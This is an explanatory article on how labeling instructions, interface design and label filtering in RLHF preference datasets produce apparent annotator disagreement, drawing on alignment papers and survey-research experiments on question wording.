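# How Labeling Instructions Create Apparent Preference Diversity in AI Alignment Data

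## How a preference label is made and where disagreement comes from

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgments of their output. A developer pays or recruits people, called annotators, to compare two or more answers to the same request, records which answer they prefer, and trains the model to produce answers like the preferred ones. Annotators often disagree. Some researchers treat the disagreement as information about human values and build models that adapt to different people or represent several views at once. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) raise the more basic question of whether the recorded choices are preferences at all.

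Two annotators may disagree because they want different things from an AI model. They may also disagree because they worked from different instructions, read the same instruction differently, or had to pick a winner because the screen had no option for a tie. *Instrument*, a term from survey research, means everything used to present the question to the annotator: instructions, examples, screen layout and answer format. An *instrument effect* is a change in labels that results from changing the instrument while the items and the annotator population stay the same. To learn anything about values from preference data, researchers have to separate instrument effects from differences between people, which first requires knowing how a single label is made.

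### From two answers to a reward

*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) reproduces a typical comparison. A user asks for interesting flavorings for beef patties. The shorter answer suggests a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix. The longer one mentions that people have put mayonnaise and mustard in beef patties, then discusses the use of mayonnaise as a weapon, and ends by offering several more recipes. The annotator must decide which answer is more helpful. An annotator who wants one usable idea will choose the shorter answer, while one who counts condiments as flavorings, or enjoys the digression, might choose the longer.

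The choice of answers limits what annotators can disagree about. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) used an automated method to describe how the paired answers differ in seven preference datasets. Annotators for two of these, PRISM and Community Alignment, received the same instruction to start conversations guided by their values. The PRISM pairs differed mostly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the topic, while the Community Alignment pairs differed more in content. Movva and colleagues attribute this to how the answers were sampled. The PRISM team drew answers from 21 models, while the Community Alignment team had one model write four answers with diverse values. If both answers in every pair share an outlook, we cannot tell from the labels whether annotators care about it.

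Annotators then receive instructions. Many developers buy their labels from a vendor. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that buyer and vendor agree on a long document of corner cases and priorities, and that the vendor delivers labels in weekly batches, with the early ones used partly for calibration. The best-known document of this kind is OpenAI's for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) includes the version that annotators used in the final evaluations. One of its examples of helpful behavior is "Not giving overly long or rambling answers". An annotator who follows that instruction will reject the mayonnaise answer, regardless of their own taste.

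The labeling interface determines how annotators can express a preference. Lambert shows a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale with no midpoint, which makes the annotator favor one answer. Developers commonly reduce ratings on either scale to a record of which answer won. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected data for an early Anthropic assistant in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They discarded comparisons with the weakest available preference and gave all the others equal weight.

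What survives is a prompt, two answers and a winner. From many thousands of such records a *reward model* learns to give any answer a numerical score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a statistical survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out in detail:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(r_A − r_B), where logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

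Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores mean a 50% chance that an annotator chooses A. If A's score is higher by 1, the chance is about 73%, and if it is higher by 2, about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If many annotators judge one pair and a share p of them choose A, the best-fitting value of r_A − r_B is log(p / (1 − p)). Only the difference matters, since adding ten points to both scores changes no probability. The developer then adjusts the language model to earn higher scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

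The formula allows for disagreement but represents all of it with one number. A 70/30 split for A produces the same modest lead whether everyone leans slightly toward A or a firm majority prefers A and a firm minority prefers B.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. Ouyang and colleagues found that their training annotators agreed 72.6% of the time. Bai and colleagues found about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers they had hired. These figures are hard to interpret alone, because people who label at random also agree some of the time. *Assessing agreement on classification tasks* (Carletta, 1996) shows that two coders who choose at random between two equally common categories agree half the time. If both put 95% of items in one category, they agree 90.5% of the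 time by chance (0.95² + 0.05²).

The kappa statistic corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators judge ten pairs and agree on eight. If each chose the longer answer five times, chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.6. Now suppose they flag harmful answers instead, and each flags one answer out of ten, but not the same one. They again agree on eight, all of them answers that neither flagged. Chance agreement is now 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so kappa is −0.11, slightly worse than chance.

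Fleiss' kappa handles more than two annotators. It averages the share of annotator pairs who agree on each item, then corrects for chance agreement, which is computed from the overall share of each category. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formulas and treats values above 0.6 as generally acceptable. Carletta reports a stricter convention from content analysis, which requires 0.8 for good reliability and allows tentative conclusions from 0.67 to 0.8, but notes that the right level depends on how the data will be used. None of these coefficients identifies the cause of disagreement, since a low kappa can result from a divided public or a gap in the instructions.

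### What would count as a difference in values

*Apparent preference diversity* is all the disagreement visible in a dataset, before anyone has separated its causes. A *genuine value difference* is a stable difference between people's judgments that persists under other reasonable instruments. This definition resembles the criteria for a real preference that Ghafouri and colleagues take from survey research: the person gives the same answer at different times and under equivalent wordings, and the answer is linked to what they actually choose and fits their related attitudes.

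Much depends here on the words "reasonable" and "equivalent." Someone who picks one answer as more helpful and the other as safer has not contradicted themselves, because they answered two different questions. An instrument effect therefore does not prove careless work. The mistake occurs when an analyst later puts the two answers in one column and treats the variation as a difference between people.

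Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works, group the causes of disagreement into the data (ambiguous or incomplete text), the task (guidelines, interface, rating scale) and the annotators (identity, personal traits, errors). They stress that these groups interact, so a text can be clear under one set of labels and ambiguous under another. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), which draws partly on interviews, matches each problem to a remedy. Instructions that leave the label undetermined need rewriting, while annotators who ignored instructions need feedback or retraining. Neither remedy suits disagreement that rests on personal values, which the same taxonomy lists separately as subjectivity. A developer who misdiagnoses the cause may therefore build a personalized model to accommodate disagreement that came only from a badly written instruction.

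### How an instrument produces disagreement

A dataset can contain batches that annotators labeled under different instructions. OpenAI changed its labeling instructions during the InstructGPT project. Ouyang and colleagues report that annotators put helpfulness first when labeling the training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. One person could follow both versions faithfully and reach opposite preferences between the same two responses to a risky request. OpenAI used the two sets of labels for different purposes, but developers sometimes train on a mixture. Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to choose the more helpful response for one dataset, and to provoke the model and choose the more harmful response for another. The core collection had about 44,000 comparisons of the first kind and 42,000 of the second, and they trained preference models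 on both together.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects the labels but is missing from the reward model's input, and give the mixed Anthropic data as an example. They prove that a reward model of the usual kind, fitted to enough data, ranks answers by their *Borda count*, which is an answer's average chance of beating the alternatives, with each hidden context weighted by its share of the data. The method does not distinguish between a kind of person and a version of the guidelines as the hidden context. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) restates the result and names the rubric as one possible hidden variable.

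Annotators given the same instructions can still judge different things if the key word is vague. Bai and colleagues largely let crowdworkers use "their own intuitions" about what was helpful or harmful, hoping that diverse data would make up for looser control. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) observes that many protocols deliberately underspecify the criteria, especially when the annotators are experts, and leave the reward model to infer them. Annotators may then interpret the criteria differently. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. All three might rank the same two answers identically if asked which was more informative. These differences are hard to detect because each annotator may apply their own interpretation consistently. The problem also arises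 in more routine tasks, such as labeling names. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the phrase "Berlin decided", in which annotators can mark Berlin as a place or as an organization until someone writes a rule for cities that stand for governments.

Annotators with no preference also have to answer. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons in which annotators chose among six degrees of preference, three on each side, or declared neither response valid. They could not call two acceptable answers equal. An annotator who sees no difference must still pick one, and two such annotators will disagree about half the time. Survey researchers call an answer from someone with no opinion a *non-attitude*. Weak preferences can also produce inconsistent labels, even when annotators can declare a tie. In *Memory-Aware Reward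 Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated judgments after three days on a scale that included "about the same", and they preferred the same side in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The "slightly better" choices were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" ones. The sample is small, but the same people judged the same answers both times, so differences between people cannot explain the reversals.

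Finally, the groups being compared may have labeled under different conditions. In the HelpSteer3 data, Scale AI managed the annotators for general, science and coding tasks, while another vendor, Translated, managed those for multilingual tasks. The multilingual annotators also had an extra instruction to penalize answers in the wrong language. Their judgments cluster near the middle of the scale, whereas the other annotators' judgments peak at a clear preference on either side. Wang and colleagues suspect that the vendors trained people differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and so produced answers closer in quality. The data are not enough to separate these explanations from a cultural difference in bluntness.

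Comparisons across datasets have the same problem. Movva and colleagues found that on LMArena, a public site where users vote between models, refusing a request lowered an answer's win rate by 31 percentage points. In Anthropic's data, complying with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowered it by 14 points. They warn that mixing such datasets may introduce contradictory signals into training. But the two datasets differ in their voters, prompts and instructions, so we can't estimate how far values differ from this contrast alone.

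### Two guidelines in one dataset

Annotators often favor longer answers. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of clinical questions, found that winning responses were systematically longer than losing ones, even where the extra length did not make them safer. The following example uses answer length to illustrate what pooling does, with invented numbers.

One population of annotators judges pairs in which one answer is longer than the other. The developer randomly gives half of them a guideline that stresses completeness, and they pick the longer answer 70% of the time. The other half get a guideline that stresses brevity, and they pick it 30% of the time. The developer then merges the labels without keeping a record of which guideline produced each one. In the merged data, the longer answer wins 50% of the time.

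If a share p of annotators pick the longer answer, two annotators drawn at random disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). This probability is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% under either guideline alone and 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 50% after the merger. The merged population looks more divided than either half did, even though no annotator's preferences changed.

Variance gives the same result and can be split into components. If a label scores 1 when the longer answer wins and 0 otherwise, its variance is p(1 − p), where p is the rate at which the longer answer wins. This is 0.21 within each half and 0.25 in the merged data. The difference of 0.04 is the squared distance between each guideline's rate and the overall rate, 0.2². The average effect of the wording therefore accounts for 16% of the variance in the merged data (0.04 of 0.25).

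Merging the labels harms the reward model more than the 16% suggests. A model trained on the completeness half would give the longer answer a lead of log(0.7 / 0.3) = +0.85, and one trained on the brevity half would give it −0.85. On the merged data the lead is zero, so the model learns no preference about length, although each guideline produced a clear majority. If 80% of the labels came from the completeness guideline, the pooled rate would be 62% and the lead +0.49, so the reward for length would depend on how many labels the developer ordered under each guideline. Fleiss' kappa would not reveal the problem. If every pair behaves this way, kappa is zero both before and after the merger, because observed agreement equals chance agreement in each case (58% before, 50% after).

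It is tempting to call the other 84% values. The merged data do not support that. Here are three populations that would produce exactly the same rates:

| How people choose | Average effect of wording | Stable differences between people | Remainder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each person picks the longer answer with a 70% chance under one guideline and a 30% chance under the other | 16% | 0% | 84%, chance variation |
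| 70% of people pick the longer answer for completeness and the shorter for brevity; 30% do the reverse | 16% | 0% | 84%, people reacting to the wording in opposite ways |
| 30% always pick the longer answer, 30% always pick the shorter, 40% follow the guideline | 16% | 60% | 24%, some people reacting to the wording and others not |

Nobody in the first two populations has a preference about length that stays the same when the guideline changes. The third has as many people with stable answers as the two rates allow. Because the rate drops from 70% to 30%, at least 40 of every 100 people must answer differently under the other guideline, so at most 60% can answer the same way under both. Even those stable answers may not all reflect values, since a person can consistently misread an instruction or skim long answers. Data with only one label per person can't distinguish these cases.

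### When instructions hide real differences

Labeling instructions can also hide real differences in preference. Suppose the developer wants less disagreement and replaces both guidelines with a rule to pick the shorter answer unless it omits something the user asked for. In pairs where nothing is missing, 95% of annotators comply. Pairwise disagreement falls to 9.5%, and the reward model learns a strong penalty on length, scoring the longer answer about 2.9 below the shorter one. If these annotators are the third population in the table, 30% of them still prefer longer answers, but the labels no longer show it.

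Selecting and filtering labels after they are collected can have the same effect as the instructions. Wang and colleagues collected three to five judgments per comparison and kept the three that agreed most. They dropped comparisons on which even those three were far apart, partly because they considered such tasks overly subjective. The remaining data have a weighted kappa (a version that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones) of 0.89, and they name the filtering as one reason it is so high. The figure describes the cleaned training set well, but it does not estimate how much people agree about AI answers.

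Ouyang and colleagues screened annotators before labeling began, preferring candidates who agreed with the researchers, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement on rankings and on flagging sensitive text. Yet the screened annotators agreed with one another slightly less often (72.6% of the time) than a separate group hired without screening (77.3%).

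## Deciding whether annotators state their own view or apply a rule

Before writing instructions, a data collector has to decide what the labels should record. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) describes two options. *Descriptive* annotation asks for each annotator's own judgment, so the dataset works like a detailed opinion survey. *Prescriptive* annotation asks annotators to apply one written standard, whether or not they agree with it. A researcher studying how ideas of hate speech differ needs descriptive labels, while a social media company enforcing a content policy needs prescriptive ones.

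The choice determines how to interpret disagreement. If annotators applying a written standard label the same post differently, either someone misapplied the standard or the standard does not determine the label. The collector can correct the label or rewrite the guidelines. If annotators are reporting their own judgments, the difference may be what the collector wanted to find, although some of it will still be error. Röttger and colleagues point out that kappa then measures at best how subjective the task is, not the quality of the data.

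Many instructions don't clearly ask annotators either to state their own view or to apply a rule. Röttger and colleagues reviewed 11 English datasets on hate speech and other abuse, and could not clearly place two of them under either approach. The instructions for one of the two list 11 detailed criteria, including whether a post uses a "problematic" hashtag. An annotator who answers no may have read the criterion narrowly or may see nothing wrong with the hashtag, and the label is the same in both cases.

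Descriptive data require many annotators per item. If 20 people judge a post and half of them call it hateful, the 95% margin of error on that share is about ±22 percentage points. Reducing it to ±5 takes about 385 people. Nine of the eleven datasets have about five labels per item or fewer, which is enough to estimate averages over many posts but not how opinion divides on a single post. Prescriptive data require fewer annotators but much more preparation, because someone has to write the guidelines and decide whose standard they will contain. The guidelines for Facebook's moderators ran to 300 pages when a whistleblower shared them in 2021.

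### One set of posts, three sets of instructions

Röttger and colleagues compared the approaches in a split-ballot experiment, in which researchers randomly assign people to different versions of a question. They recruited 60 crowdworkers in the UK and divided them into three groups of 20, each with ten men and ten women. Every group labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Question | Further guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa | Pairwise disagreement |
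| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | Ignore what other people might think | 73.9% | 0.20 | 26.1% |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines; ignore your own feelings | 93.7% | 0.78 | 6.3% |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | A one-sentence definition | 72.5% | 0.15 | 27.5% |

Detailed guidelines removed about three quarters of the pairwise disagreement compared with each of the other groups. Replacing the personal question with a rule-like one had almost no effect on its own. The one-sentence definition required a post to be abusive and to target a protected group or its members, but left annotators to decide what counts as abusive.

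The detailed guidelines raised agreement mainly by helping people agree on which posts belonged under each label, not by making one label much more common. Rearranging the kappa formula gives chance agreement as (agreement − kappa) / (1 − kappa), which is 0.67 for the personal question and 0.71 for the detailed guidelines. These values imply that the more common label made up about 80% of judgments in the personal group and 83% in the guideline group.

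The guidelines may have cleared up confusion, or they may have suppressed real beliefs. If the problem was confusion, people with a one-sentence definition had to guess where abuse begins, and detailed criteria spared them the guess. Much of the 26% was then never a difference in values. If the guidelines suppressed beliefs, it was because the prompt told that group to disregard their feelings, and their labels would match even if they privately disagreed as much as everyone else. Röttger and colleagues favor this second explanation. They found no systematic difference between the personal and short-definition groups in which posts divided annotators, and infer that annotators with little guidance fall back on their own views.

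Ambiguous posts could also produce this pattern, since a sarcastic post is hard to classify under either question. The experiment can't show which explanation is right because each person answered only one version. Asking the guideline group afterward whether they personally found each post hateful would help. If their answers divided as the personal group's did, the guidelines had hidden a real difference of opinion. If they mostly agreed, either the original disagreement was mostly about what "hateful" meant or the guidelines had changed people's minds.

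The three-quarters figure may not hold for other tasks. The researchers used only posts on which three earlier annotators had split two to one, which excluded the easy cases, and none of the posts were AI answers. The two rule-like prompts also differed in more than the length of the guidance. In the version printed in the appendix, only the prompt with detailed guidelines includes a request for objective judgments.

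### Asking about features and asking about violations

A collector who wants annotators to apply a rule can show them the rule and ask whether an item breaks it, or ask them factual questions about the item and work out violations from the answers. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging facts, judging norms* that these two procedures give different labels.

The researchers wrote four fictional codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, a dog policy for an apartment building, and guidelines for an online forum. Each code prohibited three features. The apartment building, for instance, banned dogs that were large, badly groomed or aggressive-looking. For each code, the researchers selected 2,000 images or comments and collected 20 labels per object in each condition from crowdworkers in the United States and Canada. In the feature condition, people did not see the rule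 and said whether each feature was present. The researchers counted a violation if a person answered yes to any of the three. In the rule condition, people read the rule, judged whether the object broke it, and then marked the features that justified their answer.

In all four settings, the feature questions implied more violations, although logically the results should match. The average difference was 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs and less than 8 for clothing and comments. The share of objects with a statistically significant difference ranged from 3.5% for comments to 37.8% for meals. It was 63.3% among meals on which at least 20% of the feature-based labels disagreed.

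Some of the gap could come from how the researchers combined the answers about individual features. If a person has a 10% chance of wrongly saying yes to each of three features, the chance of at least one wrong yes is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. A single question about the rule gives only one opportunity for that mistake. But people in the rule condition also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often, so combining the answers cannot explain the whole gap.

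Another possibility is that people who knew the rule had more context. What counts as high skin exposure may differ between a party and an office. Balagopalan and colleagues therefore added a condition in which people learned the purpose of the feature questions before answering them, such as judging whether clothes "could be worn in an office or school setting". The labels still differed significantly from those in the rule condition. For meals and dogs, the added context had no significant effect on the feature answers. For comments, it raised the share of objects with a significant difference from about 4% to 10%.

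The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge a violation because a mistaken verdict, unlike a mistaken description, could harm someone. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly.

The difference carried over to models. Balagopalan and colleagues trained image and text classifiers on each kind of label, then tested them against people's rule judgments on new objects. Classifiers trained on feature labels were less accurate and predicted too many violations. The loss of accuracy was comparable to corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the data. On the comments, where results varied more between training runs, using better-matched labels improved accuracy by 5.5%, while using a larger model improved it by only 2.1%. These classifiers were small even in 2023, and the comparisons to corrupted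 or discarded data may not hold for current models, though a more capable model would still learn from whichever labels it received.

The term "descriptive" can cause confusion because Balagopalan and colleagues use it for their feature questions, which did not ask for personal opinions. They also count both of Röttger and colleagues' approaches as descriptive, reasoning that both ask whether a post has some quality and neither asks whether it violates a policy. The practical lesson for people collecting labels is to ask annotators for verdicts if the model will give verdicts.

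### Where published alignment projects stand

The instructions AI developers publish often mix personal judgment with rules. The Anthropic data described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* are close to the descriptive end, since the crowdworkers largely relied on their own intuitions. The expanded instructions asked them to use their "overall judgment" about which answer was a thoughtful, honest and reasonable attempt to help, but also included firm rules. Workers were never to reward the assistant for inventing the price of a flight, and the assistant was supposed to politely refuse requests for help with something highly inappropriate.

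Anthropic sent additional advice over Slack to only a select group of about 30 workers. One suggestion let them treat either all factual inaccuracy or only confident inaccuracy as harmful, so two workers could follow it faithfully and label the same answer differently. Workers also did not always follow the written instructions. These warned that the model often fabricated web links, yet Bai and colleagues report that workers often preferred responses with links that did not work.

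OpenAI's InstructGPT project relied more on rules. Its instructions for final evaluations, published in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, prioritized truthfulness and harmlessness, but annotators were to favor the more helpful output if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not in a high-stakes area such as medical or legal advice. In borderline cases, they were to consider which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant. Annotators therefore used personal preference when the rules didn't settle a case, and the final ranking does not show which annotators did this or in which cases.

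The same project shows how developers can narrow a vague question. OpenAI first asked annotators whether an output was "potentially harmful". Ouyang and colleagues dropped that question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the output, and replaced it with more specific ones, such as whether the output denigrated a protected class. In a separate toxicity test, the middle score covered text that was slightly toxic or that "some people" could consider toxic. To use that score, annotators may have to predict other people's opinions rather than state their own view or apply a standard. Röttger and colleagues' personal prompt told annotators not to make such predictions.

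Later projects gave more of the labeling to models. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic kept human labels for helpfulness but had a language model judge harmlessness against written principles. OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) starts from labeling rules specific enough for different annotators to reach the same judgment. In a simplified example, a good refusal contains a short apology and a statement that the model cannot help, and scores 7. The annotator deducts a point for each undesirable quality, such as judgmental language, and gives a 1 if the refusal contains disallowed content. A language model can apply rules this specific in place of a human annotator.

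OpenAI's method computes a safety reward from separate propositions about each response. These propositions resemble the feature questions in Balagopalan and colleagues' experiment, although OpenAI fits the reward to rankings rather than declaring a violation whenever one feature is present. Still, the experiment is a good reason to compare such scores with people's direct judgments of whether a response breaks the policy.

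### The discretion that principles leave

A list of principles can look prescriptive and still leave annotators much to decide. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) call this latitude *alignment discretion* in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*. In their example, a user who feels tired and has trouble concentrating asks for health advice. The principles are to be accurate, refer people to experts and reduce anxiety. An accurate list of possible diagnoses may frighten the user, and a reassuring answer may be wrong. Annotators who accept all three principles but rank them differently will choose different answers.

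To measure discretion, Buyl and colleagues check which of two responses each principle favors. There is a consensus if at least one principle favors a response and none favors the other. There is a conflict if principles favor different responses, and indifference if no principle favors either. Annotators need discretion only under conflict or indifference. Buyl and colleagues call an annotator's choice arbitrary if it goes against a consensus.

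They applied this method to Anthropic's harmlessness data and to PKU-SafeRLHF, another publicly available safety dataset, using 21 general principles. GPT-4o judged which response each principle favored. The principles conflicted on roughly 15% to 20% of pairs. Where the principles had a consensus, the human labels went against it 28.9% of the time in the Anthropic data and 14.4% of the time in the PKU data.

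"Arbitrary" is too strong a word for these choices, because the 21 principles came from a later project. Anthropic's workers never saw them and may have been following their own instructions. The consensus also depends on how GPT-4o interprets the principles. When GPT-4o picked the better response in the Anthropic data, it contradicted the consensus less than 1% of the time, compared with 9.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 15.6% for DeepSeek-V3. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that even judging a single principle can require discretion. The 28.9% therefore measures disagreement between the human labels and one model's reading of one list of principles.

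The PKU data offer better evidence about instructions because they include separate labels for which response is better overall, more helpful and safer. Buyl and colleagues used each set of labels to infer how annotators ranked the principles. The helpfulness ranking ordered 25.6% of pairs of principles differently from the overall ranking, and the safety ranking ordered 32.1% differently. The values inferred this way therefore depend on which question the annotators were asked.

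More recent model specifications, in which developers set out how their models should behave, raise the same problem. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), three language models judged whether 5,000 responses complied with OpenAI's specification. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.42, and the researchers traced most disagreements to different interpretations of the text rather than oversight. In one case they disagreed about whether an educational answer on loan-underwriting algorithms needed an explicit financial-advice disclaimer. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) cites a similar result for a list of principles reconstructed from preference data, which different interpreters applied the same way only 73% of the time.

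*SpecEval* (2025) appears to find less disagreement. It had models score compliance with specifications from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and nearly all the judges' average scores were within 0.05 of the mean across judges. But judges with similar averages can still disagree on individual responses. Two judges that each reject 10% of responses have the same average even if they never reject the same one.

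These model judgments can help find gaps in a draft before anyone hires annotators, though they don't measure what people value. *Mind the Gap* (2026) summarizes this research as finding that strong disagreement between models' behavior in difficult cases predicts problems in the specification. A collector could have several models apply the draft guidelines, then rewrite the passages that the models interpret differently. The models may share an interpretation that people do not, so a pilot with human annotators is still necessary.

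### Checking whether annotators used the rule

Annotators can agree on a label without having applied the guidelines. Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues (2024), in *Let Guidelines Guide You*, asked four people to classify 200 news sentences as subjective or objective using 12 guidelines. Two assigned labels in the usual way. The other two did not see the labels and recorded which guidelines applied to each sentence, and the researchers converted those guidelines into labels.

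In the second batch of 100 sentences, the two pairs of annotators had similar agreement on labels. Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement, was 0.62 for the pair using the usual method and 0.58 for the pair who recorded which guidelines applied. But the pair who recorded guidelines reached only 0.39 on which ones applied, so they often had different reasons for the same label. The pair using the usual method said they relied more on their own criteria and consulted the guidelines mainly for difficult sentences. With two people per method, these numbers are only illustrative. Recording guidelines took about 150 minutes per batch instead of 60, so a collector might ask for it only on a sample.

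*Beyond Black-Box Labels* (Rair, Goupil et al., 2026) describes a way to find the criteria that annotators disagree about. Annotators answer yes or no to each criterion separately, and the analysis covers only items on which at least one person said yes. Otherwise, easy agreement that a criterion is absent can hide disagreement about where it applies. Suppose five annotators split three to two on five items and all say no on another 95. Their pairwise agreement is 97% overall but only 40% on the five items that received a yes.

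Rair and colleagues tried this on commercial documents, where annotators looked for reasons to buy a product. Most of the instability came from a few criteria. The categories were meant to be mutually exclusive, but nearly half of the sentences that fit any category fit more than one. If annotators are supposed to apply a rule, an unstable criterion may need tighter wording, and overlapping categories may need a redesign. Under a descriptive approach, the same patterns could reflect legitimate differences between annotators or sentences that make several points. The method can't show which interpretation is right, so the collector has to choose an approach before looking at the votes.

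Anyone who uses the data later needs to know which approach the collector chose. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a review of how papers from 2018 to 2025 report human annotation, counts guidelines as released only if someone could realistically repeat the annotation with the materials provided. For preference data, those materials would have to include the exact question, every version of the guidelines, and any advice annotators received in chat.

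## Testing the wording of the instructions

Even after a collector has decided whose judgment to record, two wordings of the question that look interchangeable can produce different labels. A split-ballot experiment, the design Röttger and colleagues used to compare guidelines, tests for this by randomly assigning annotators to one wording or the other. The groups then differ only by chance, so any difference in their answers larger than chance would explain comes from the wording. Survey researchers had run such comparisons for 100 years by the time Krosnick's *Experiments for Evaluating Survey Questions* appeared in 2010.

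### What survey experiments found

In the classic example, from 1941, Donald Rugg asked half of a sample whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and the other half whether it should forbid them. In the first group, 75% would not allow the speeches, but only 54% of the second group would forbid them, even though the two answers seem equivalent. Frankovic's *Forbid Or Allow?* describes this experiment and several later ones, including two from the 1989 General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults.

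| Topic | Would forbid | Would not allow | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speeches against democracy (1941) | 54% | 75% | 21 points |
| Marriages between blacks and whites (1989) | 19% | 32% | 13 points |
| A speech by an admitted communist (1989) | 34% | 35% | 1 point |

Rugg's own explanation, quoted in Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask*, was that "forbid" makes the threat to civil liberties more apparent. In *Not forbidding isn't allowing*, Hippler and Schwarz (1986) instead attribute the difference to people who don't care either way. These people endorse neither forbidding nor allowing, so they answer no to both questions. Excluding people who gave no answer, 54% of Rugg's respondents wanted to forbid the speeches and 25% wanted to allow them. By this explanation, the remaining 21% were indifferent. Four experiments with 1,008 German adults supported it.

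*The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* (Holleman, 2006) reports ten more experiments and concludes that people with similar attitudes translate them into different answers depending on the verb. "Yes, forbid" and "yes, allow" both sound extreme, which puts moderate people off, but this explains only part of the gap. The answers to "allow" questions also have less definite meanings. This matters to anyone collecting labels, because a gap of 21 points can appear without anyone changing their mind about the speeches. Anthropic asked workers to pick the more harmful of two responses, and a project that asks for the safer one can't assume that its labels will be the exact reverse of Anthropic's.

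The word "welfare" has a larger effect. Smith (1987), in *That Which We Call Welfare by Any Other Name Would Smell Sweeter*, compared surveys from 1968 to 1985 and found that support for more spending on the poor exceeded support for more spending on welfare by an average of 39 percentage points. Some of those surveys also differed in other ways, but the General Social Survey randomized the wording in 1984, 1985 and 1986. Rasinski, in *The Effect of Question Wording on Public Support for Government Spending*, analyzed all three years. In 1985, 65.2% of respondents asked about "assistance to the poor" thought the country spent too little on it, compared with 19.8% of those asked about "welfare". The gap has lasted. AP-NORC (2020), a polling center, reports 62% for assistance to the poor and 19% for welfare, though the welfare figure is from 2014.

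Smith tested whether "welfare" was a code word for race and whether it reminded people of waste. If it were a code word for race, support for welfare spending should track racial attitudes more closely than support for spending on the poor does, but the two associations were almost identical (0.228 and 0.237 in 1984, on a scale where 1 is a perfect association). Smith found some support for the waste explanation. People who opposed welfare spending tended to think their own taxes were too high, while people who opposed spending on the poor were slightly less likely to think so. This evidence is indirect, since the surveys had no questions about government waste, and the link between welfare and taxes vanished in 1985, a result Smith treats as an outlier. Still, it suggests that the two groups were judging somewhat different things, a set of programs and a set of people, so someone could support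 one and oppose the other without contradiction.

### How wording changes differences between groups

A change in wording can shift some groups' answers more than others', which makes comparisons between groups unreliable. In Rasinski's results for 1985, women were more likely than men to say that the country spent too little on welfare (21.7% against 17.5%). When the question referred to assistance to the poor instead, men were slightly more likely to say so (66.6% against 64.0%).

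The reversal was larger on crime in 1984. When the question was about halting or reducing crime, 75.1% of people with some college education and 68.6% of high school graduates thought the country spent too little. When it was about law enforcement, the college group was less likely than the high school graduates to think so, at 53.5% against 65.3%. Schuman and Presser (1977), in *Question Wording as an Independent Variable in Survey Analysis*, had already warned that the tone of a word can affect conclusions about how opinions correlate with education. Similarly, a developer who compares annotators from two countries under a single set of instructions may find a difference that depends on the wording.

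Rasinski also examined why wording changes answers, and found that several of these differences were largest among college-educated or conservative respondents. This doesn't fit the traditional view that loaded phrases persuade people with weak opinions, which predicts that wording should mostly affect people with little education or moderate politics. Rasinski concludes that wording more often changes what people think the question is about. If that is right, hiring more educated annotators won't remove the effects of wording.

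Many changes of wording have little or no consistent effect. Five issues in the experiments had substantially different labels, but only crime, drug addiction and welfare showed a significant difference in all three years. Defense and foreign aid did not. For six other issues, the labels differed only by a positive phrase, such as "improving and protecting the nation's health" in place of "health". Only two of these showed a significant change every year. One was aid to cities. In 1985, 20.8% thought the country spent too little on "assistance to big cities", while 45.7% thought it spent too little on "solving the problems of big cities". It would have been hard to predict that the added phrase would consistently matter for cities but not for health.

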